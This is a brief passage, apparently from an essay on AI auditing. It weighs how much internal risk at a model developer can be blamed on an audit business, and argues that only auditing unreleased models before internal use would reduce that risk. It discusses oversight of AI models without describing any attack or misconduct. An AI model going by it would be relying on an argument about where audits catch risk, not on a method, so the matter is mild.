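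The share of the internal risk that a critic can attribute to the people who built the detector also depends on how much revenue the audit brings the developer. If one bank's fees are a tiny part of the developer's budget, most of the risk would have existed without the audit, and the critic shouldn't attribute all of it to them. If audits opened up whole industries, the share would be larger. Either way, a better audit of the bank's agent would not reduce the internal risk. To reduce that risk, somebody would also have to audit the unreleased model before the developer's own staff started to rely on it.
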